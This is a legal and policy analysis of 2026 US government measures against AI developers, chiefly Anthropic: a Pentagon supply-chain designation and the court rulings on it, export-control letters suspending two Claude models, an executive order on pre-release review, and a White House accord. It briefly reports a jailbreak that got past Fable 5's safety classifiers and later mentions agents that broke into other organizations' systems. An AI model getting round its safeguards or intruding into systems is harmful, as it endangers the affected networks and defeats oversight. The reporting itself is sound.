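Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe they can force a company to accept contracts for products it does not ordinarily supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to grant such a power clearly, and did not. Courts have also grown sceptical of agencies that claim vast authority from ambiguous laws. The Commerce Department's own regulations let companies reject a priority order for an item they do not supply.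 But this rule applies unless the department directs otherwise, so the executive branch could remove the protection.

The Pentagon could have demanded the existing version of Claude without the contractual limits on its use. The government would argue that it wanted the same weights on different terms, and that the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president chooses covers the change. Anthropic would answer that its usage limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win but that the breadth of the allocation power favours the government.

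A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its restrictions would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point to the DPA's definition of services, which includes the development of critical technology. However, when the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The comparison is inexact, since the FBI relied on a weaker statute than the DPA. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled free speech question, since a company might argue that its choices in training a model express its values.

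Under this distinction, the state has its strongest claim to a successor model that the company would have trained anyway. Once the model existed, a priority order could put the Pentagon ahead of other customers. The state's claim would be much weaker if it wanted a successor built to its own specification, and weakest if the company had decided that training the model would be unsafe.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

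Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. A specialised version, Claude Gov, followed in March 2025. Its rules were looser than the commercial product's and allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

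That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic that its models could join a new department-wide platform only if the company accepted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (the use of weapons that kill without a person in control). Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. On surveillance, Anthropic objected that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not resolve the objection.

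Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the DPA to compel it to provide its services without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

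The following afternoon, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth directed his department to make the designation. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even in work unrelated to defence. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notices under two separate statutes.

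The government argued that the elected president and his appointees decide how the armed forces fight, within limits set by Congress, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that its terms amounted to an "operational veto". He said in court that Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit case. The institute accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but not that the company may keep a private veto over lawful operations once the military depends on its product. Neither lawsuit had to decide the wider question of whether a firm should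 be able to overrule an elected government. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The measures quickly led federal agencies to cut off access to Claude and more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with concerns. Yet on 4 March, the day the notices arrived, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

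### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two statutes provide different routes of appeal. In the federal district court in San Francisco, it challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a 2010 defence procurement law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider orders. The other designation rested on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company can challenge an exclusion under that law in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

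Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. She read this as aimed at covert acts, and held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, which undermined the Pentagon's original fear that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. The government stopped pressing that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future model. Lin found no evidence for this either, and noted that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to deploy it.

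She also found that the Pentagon had not followed the required procedure. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He declared them unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. The department's regulations required its intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

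Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a chance to respond beforehand. She cited the threat to use the DPA as evidence that the security rationale was a pretext, since an order under that act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for his order to contractors. Lin rejected the separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

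### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in the military's choice of AI suppliers during an armed conflict. The judges traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal, according to *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

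On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority argued mainly from the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped the model from doing things government users asked for. The majority concluded that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might fail when soldiers needed it. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

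Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. In her view, the ruling lets the secretary make any such contractor choose between agreeing to his demands and risking designation as a national-security threat.

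### Why the statutes led to different results

Much of the difference comes from the wording. Section 3252 requires an adversary, whereas section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as reading "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control. On that reading, the law applies to what Anthropic does regardless of its motive, so a restriction added for safety can count in the same way as one added to cause harm.

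The courts also viewed the facts differently. Lin described the two disputed limits as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them in the Pentagon's systems. The D.C. Circuit majority focused on training, and was right that a developer can enforce its limits there by making the model refuse. But any vendor's model can refuse a task unexpectedly, and the government had conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

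The judges disagreed about motive and procedure too. The actions challenged before Lin included Trump's and Hegseth's public attacks, and she saw retaliation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the designation, and found that the Pentagon had acted over an essential contract term. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority treated procedural shortfalls as harmless because following the procedure would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin had refused to make that assumption about the statute in her case, relying partly on the D.C. Circuit's own August ruling in favour of Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had labelled a military company.

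### What has happened since

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, either before the same panel or the full court. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also warned that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

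Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a prediction on, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott.

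### Refusing to train a successor on the state's terms

If the Pentagon asked a developer to train its next model without certain safety restrictions and the developer refused, the D.C. Circuit's ruling would probably let the Pentagon exclude it from defence work. The refusal would directly concern training, which is the conduct the majority relied on, and the developer's safety reasons would be no defence. Under Lin's reading of section 3252, an open refusal is not sabotage, and punishing the company for publicly explaining it would be unconstitutional. But Lin also allows the Pentagon to choose another supplier, so the developer could lose its contract under either ruling.

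Neither ruling would let the government stop the developer from training the successor for other customers, or force it to train one. When the government acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls instead. An exclusion puts pressure on a company through lost revenue, so the effect depends on how much the company earns from defence. Anthropic estimated that the measures against it would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The estimate included the government-wide ban and the boycott that Lin struck down, so the surviving designation should cost less.

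The president would need the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel the training. Rozenshtein expects that a company would obey such an order under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and ask a court to suspend it within days. The government's legal position would be weakest in this case because it would be demanding a new product. It would also have trouble both excluding and compelling the same company, because the two actions depend on contradictory claims about the company.

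The government may not need to compel anyone if another developer accepts its terms. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and xAI had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. A company can refuse to supply its own successor on the state's terms, but the state can still obtain one from a rival.

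## Export-control letters as a way to stop a model

The Pentagon can exclude a developer from defence work but cannot stop it from serving other customers. The Commerce Department can restrict that business because it controls what American companies may supply to foreigners. In June 2026 it used this power against Anthropic, and within hours two of the company's models were offline for all users worldwide.

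### How US export control works

The US Constitution gives Congress authority over foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of its control over exports to the executive branch. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes how three departments divide the work. The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury enforces sanctions, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Commerce acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). ECRA has no expiry date, unlike the DPA's power to command companies. An earlier export-control law lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the system running for the next 17 years by declaring a national emergency.

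BIS's rules, the Export Administration Regulations, centre on a public list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its buyer and its use. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have added the weights of advanced AI models to the list. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

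The regulations also treat some releases inside the United States as exports. If a company in San Francisco releases controlled technology or source code to an engineer from India, this counts as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rule does not cover releases to U.S. citizens or green-card holders.

BIS can restrict an item without amending the list by sending a company an is-informed letter, which tells the company it now needs a licence for a named item. The letter takes effect at once, with no need for a proposed rule or public comment. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it issued a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Before June 2026, the government had never used export controls to restrict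 access to an AI model.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking attempts.

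Officials had already considered export controls on Mythos a few weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access. Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that they held off when Anthropic withdrew the access. Fable 5 seemed to have official approval. A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test the model and agreed to its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

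Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon alerted the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before it gave any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

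Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Better record-keeping might not have helped much, because barring foreigners from a model that anyone can use over the internet in practice means barring everyone. The R Street Institute points out that customers open accounts with little more than an email address and can disguise their location, and that an American could pass the model's answers to a foreigner.

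Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. Tom Brown, a co-founder, led the talks instead of Dario Amodei, whom White House officials distrusted (IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*). On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organizations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

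Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", though no statute requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. This is de facto licensing, because companies need permission in practice.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also commits to letting government testers examine its most advanced models and their safeguards before release, lending them technical staff, setting aside computing power for their work and reporting serious bypasses quickly. It presents some of these commitments as a continuation of earlier cooperation.

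### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government has never published its evidence. The fullest account from its side, summarized in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), came from David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He compared what the jailbreak made possible to a working cyber weapon. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

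Anthropic answered the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the faults in it, which exposed minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, almost no frontier developer could release anything.

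Anthropic then spent two weeks going through Amazon's report with officials and other partners, and tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Chinese military intelligence would therefore not have needed Fable 5 for this work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing Anthropic.

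The comparison is the most specific evidence that either side has published, though Anthropic ran it and Amazon's report is not public. It does not address whether Fable 5's safeguards had larger gaps. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. An official who saw one small gap might reasonably have feared a larger one that would give the public something close to Mythos. Anthropic had itself said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. It responds that nobody had found one, and that Amazon's technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos.

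Anthropic fixed the reported flaw with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. The letter worked if Sacks is right that the company had refused to act, but if Anthropic is right, the government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people over something that weaker models could already do.

Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Hegseth, whose department was still in court with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. Neither fact proves that the order was a reprisal. Two weeks later the administration did ask OpenAI to restrict its next release, GPT-5.6, but the request was informal.

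### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied partly on section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the part of ECRA on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The section requires the president to lead several agencies in identifying such technologies, with a period for public comment. The commerce secretary then controls exports of the technologies "identified pursuant to" that process, and may begin by "informing a person that a license is required".

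Section 4817 therefore permits letters like Lutnick's, but on its most natural reading only for technology that the agencies have already identified. The government has not shown that they had identified Claude or any model like it. The section also bars the secretary from controlling technology protected by section 1702(b), a provision of the law on emergency economic powers that protects "informational materials" such as books and films. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, describes this protection as a limit on sanctions that the export regulations lack. But section 4817 incorporates the protection, so a company could invoke it against a letter like Lutnick's. A court would have to decide whether an AI model or its answers count as informational materials, and there is no obvious precedent.

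Lutnick's other ground was a regulation on military intelligence. It lets BIS require a licence when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or certain other states, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews these licence applications with a presumption of denial. Lutnick applied the rule to all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

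The government could reply that a Chinese officer can sign up from anywhere under a false name, so only a general ban would keep the model from him. Rozenshtein accepts that this risk could justify a ban as a precaution, but only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, and the two sides dispute whether they were.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back, but the weights are not transferred. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export so long as no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control to remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

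The Harvard Law Review essay applies the objection to foreigners inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

Commerce would probably answer that access to a model allows distillation, in which a laboratory asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself says that Chinese companies have copied its models' abilities this way. The essay compares this to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, although a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it, so, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make access a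 release either. But distillation may be a good deal easier and more useful than reconstructing source code, and BIS could decide that the difference matters.

Rozenshtein finds the government's authority "plausible", and much more so than the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. His reasoning depends on what the government controlled. The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but a control on weights would not affect customers, who never receive them. The model's answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A model that explained how to build a controlled cyberattack tool would arguably be exporting technology. He thinks it is far from clear that access to the running model is an export.

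The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not mention particular answers or any controlled item that those answers would help someone build. That objection is strong against the letter as written, but BIS could write a letter that addresses it. The two analyses otherwise largely agree. Both doubt that access alone is an export and regard the weights as controllable technology.

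### Congress and the courts

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had gone through the process for identifying emerging technologies, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. They also asked who would decide on restoring access and whether other developers would get similar letters. They requested a reply by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented. He does not appear to have answered them publicly.

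In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, appeared before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. He denied having acted on a phone call and said the decision to send the letter rested on the Commerce Department's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said that is-informed letters do not need their approval and that they had not reviewed this one. One department can therefore impose a restriction alone, although several help decide whether to grant an exception.

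Kessler pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, for the technical assessment. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department has not explained this apparent conflict. The researchers may have reached that view only after the letter, or Lutnick may have given more weight to what would happen if the safeguards failed.

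Kessler also told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the voluntary review system that Trump set up ten days before the letter. The threat of a letter thus makes the nominally voluntary system harder to refuse.

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with staff in Canada, filed a complaint in Washington on 23 June asking the court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion, which had built its platform on Fable 5, argued among other things that the government had gone beyond what ECRA allows (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The controls ended a week later, so there was little left for the court to cancel. No court appears to have ruled on whether they were lawful.

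ECRA would also make a future challenge harder, because it exempts the department's export-control work from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that govern rulemaking and allow people to sue over agency decisions (U.S. Code). A company would have to show that the secretary had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, not just that a letter was arbitrary. The National Academies described a similar position under the previous export law in 1991, when courts could examine the department's decisions in only a few instances and companies found it far easier to contest a penalty than an administrative decision. ECRA's exemption also has an exception concerning penalties. A company might therefore get its fullest hearing by disobeying a letter and waiting for the department to punish it, but few executives would risk criminal charges to do so.

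### Whether a letter could stop successor training

Both of Lutnick's legal grounds cover only exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within a foreign country). An American engineer in San Francisco who uses Fable 5 to write code for its successor is not exporting anything. An AI agent running on American servers has no nationality, so its work isn't an export either. BIS therefore could not use a letter to prohibit a laboratory from using its current model to build the next one, or from carrying out the training run.

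A letter could, however, bar some of a laboratory's staff from working on the model. The government's legal position is stronger against a laboratory's foreign staff than against its customers, because researchers who handle weights directly do receive the technology. Even the critical Harvard Law Review essay accepts that this is probably a release. An employer also knows its employees' immigration status, so it could obey the letter without closing the model to everyone. Researchers on work visas would have to stop using the model until BIS granted a licence, and under the military-intelligence rule BIS applies a presumption of denial. Mayer Brown warns that on a broad reading of the June letter, foreign employees who only develop or maintain the surrounding infrastructure might need licences too.

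The effect on a successor would depend on how many of the laboratory's key researchers are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein thinks that a lasting control would make it very hard for American developers to recruit the foreign talent they depend on. In the short term, it could also keep out researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. These effects should weaken as AI agents take over more of the research. A laboratory where agents did nearly all the work could lose its foreign staff and continue with a few dozen Americans.

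Lutnick does not seem to have been trying to slow Anthropic's research. His second letter let the company's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and since Fable 5 is the same model underneath, this restored most of the access the first letter had removed. A different secretary could keep the restriction on staff while lifting it for customers.

A letter could also limit where training happens. Copying weights to a data centre abroad is clearly an export, so BIS could require a company to keep any work that uses those weights inside the United States. But each letter applies only to the models it names, so BIS would have to learn that a successor existed and then write another letter to cover it. Officials would learn about a finished model through the pre-release testing that Anthropic has promised, but not necessarily about one still in training.

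The government has more influence through sales. Developers rely partly on income from current models to pay for the next training run, so an official who can stop those sales can ask for almost anything in return for restoring them. In June Anthropic gave early access, staff and computing. An official could as easily ask a company to delay its next training run or remove a restriction from its next model, and no statute specifies which conditions are prohibited. A company that wanted to refuse would have to decide how many weeks it could go without the revenue while a court considered the case.

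The main restraint on such a bargain in June was political. The shutdown cut off people who defend computer networks in the United States and allied countries, and within a week four members of Congress from both parties were demanding explanations. The R Street Institute argues that it also gave other countries a reason to build their own AI, since Washington had shown that it could withdraw American models without explanation. Rozenshtein thinks the administration wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American industry. This political pressure arises because a released model has users who notice its removal. A letter about an unreleased model would provoke no such protest, but it could lawfully restrict little more than the laboratory's foreign staff and the movement of the model's weights.

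## Executive orders, informal requests and voluntary accords

The export-control letter to Anthropic rested on a statute, and a court could have ruled on it. In 2026 the White House also influenced AI models without relying on a statute. Without a vote in Congress, a president can instruct his own departments, ask a company for a favour, or invite its chief executive to sign a promise. The company can legally refuse the favour or the promise, but the same administration buys its products and can restrict its foreign sales, so refusing may be expensive.

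An early case came in the spring, when the White House asked Anthropic not to give any more customers access to Mythos. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI policy, officials seemed to worry that the wrong people would be able to use the model's hacking abilities. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The White House had no specific authority to block the expansion and no threshold for stepping in. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that would have worsened an already poor relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

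### Executive Order 14409

An executive order is an instruction to federal departments. It can impose duties on a private company only where the president already has the power to do so, as when President Biden used the DPA to make developers report large training runs. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It does not rely on any such power over developers. Most of it is about defending government computers against hackers, but Section 3 deals with new AI models.

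Section 3 changed shortly before the signing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had a nearly identical order ready in late May and had invited AI executives, but abruptly postponed it. Trump said the order could have hurt American competitiveness. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits the shorter period to David Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised the president. He also kept the scheme voluntary, though others wanted it mandatory. Sacks, who founded the investment firm Craft Ventures, had more influence on the final text than Congress did.

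The order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to develop a classified way to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies. The order itself does not define "covered frontier model". The law firm Latham & Watkins warns in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) that the exact threshold may never become public, so a company may have to ask the government whether its model qualifies. Laws in California, New York and Illinois instead define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which a developer can check for itself.

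The test measures only hacking ability. A model that was much better than its predecessor at AI research, but no better at breaking into computers, could stay below the threshold even though it would matter a great deal for training successors. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift in federal policy away from the safety of AI models themselves and towards security against outside threats.

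The order then sets out a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model "under development" is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Latham & Watkins points out that the 30 days come before release to those partners, which is usually earlier than release to the public. The order specifies no outcome for the review, and nothing in it would let testers extend the review or refuse the release if they found something alarming. The framework also lets companies "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners", a clause that became important within weeks.

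Before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the Commerce Department's standards institute access to major models for testing before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not cover every developer or make the results public. Under the new order, only companies that take part may face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data. The government is also a customer, and three days after the order Trump signed a memorandum telling the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA, which helps decide which models need review, is therefore also among the agencies that want to use them.

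The last clause of Section 3 rules out using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It names the "development" of models as well as their release, so on its face it excludes federal approval of training runs. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the clause. But it limits only Section 3, and Section 5 preserves every power that departments have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore require a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 ten days later without contradicting the order. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a company could not sue if officials started to demand permission. Trump can also change or withdraw the order at any time, as he did with Biden's.

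### Approval "customer by customer"

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. In late June, before they had finished, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed to the request, seeing it as a path to a public launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", and that he had made clear this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

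The request came from the White House, but the Commerce Department had issued the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier. Gold found that AI companies were unsure which agency was in charge.

In mid-July CNBC reported that the practice was spreading. Two people familiar with the matter said that officials were now choosing which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Developers had previously chosen them through their own programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. One of the sources said that future rollouts would need explicit government approval of each partner. That week the administration had launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order called for. A source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of deciding who got access to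 new models, but the order gives it the much narrower job of coordinating the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

A White House official denied all this, telling CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for AI releases, that companies can choose whether to take part in meetings and testing, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

The denial is legally correct, since nobody has identified a statute that required OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. But according to Altman's internal memo, the company would not add a customer until the government agreed. The memo is fairly good evidence because he had little reason to mislead his staff. The wider claim about future models is weaker because it depends on anonymous sources.

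### What the companies asked for and what they signed

By then the two companies most affected had begun asking for ways to slow AI development. In early June Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, and warned about recursive self-improvement (Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). Within weeks OpenAI called for an international organization that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*). In September, after both companies had reported that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems, Amodei called for developers to pace the release of new models. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported him. Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising such worries, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump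 announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

Trump invited the chief executives to the White House on 29 September, where they signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (On the same day he ordered departments to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows.) Besides Trump, the signatories were Amodei, Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

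- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models "during training and deployment", covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

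None of the four layers concerns the pace of development, which Amodei had asked about. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

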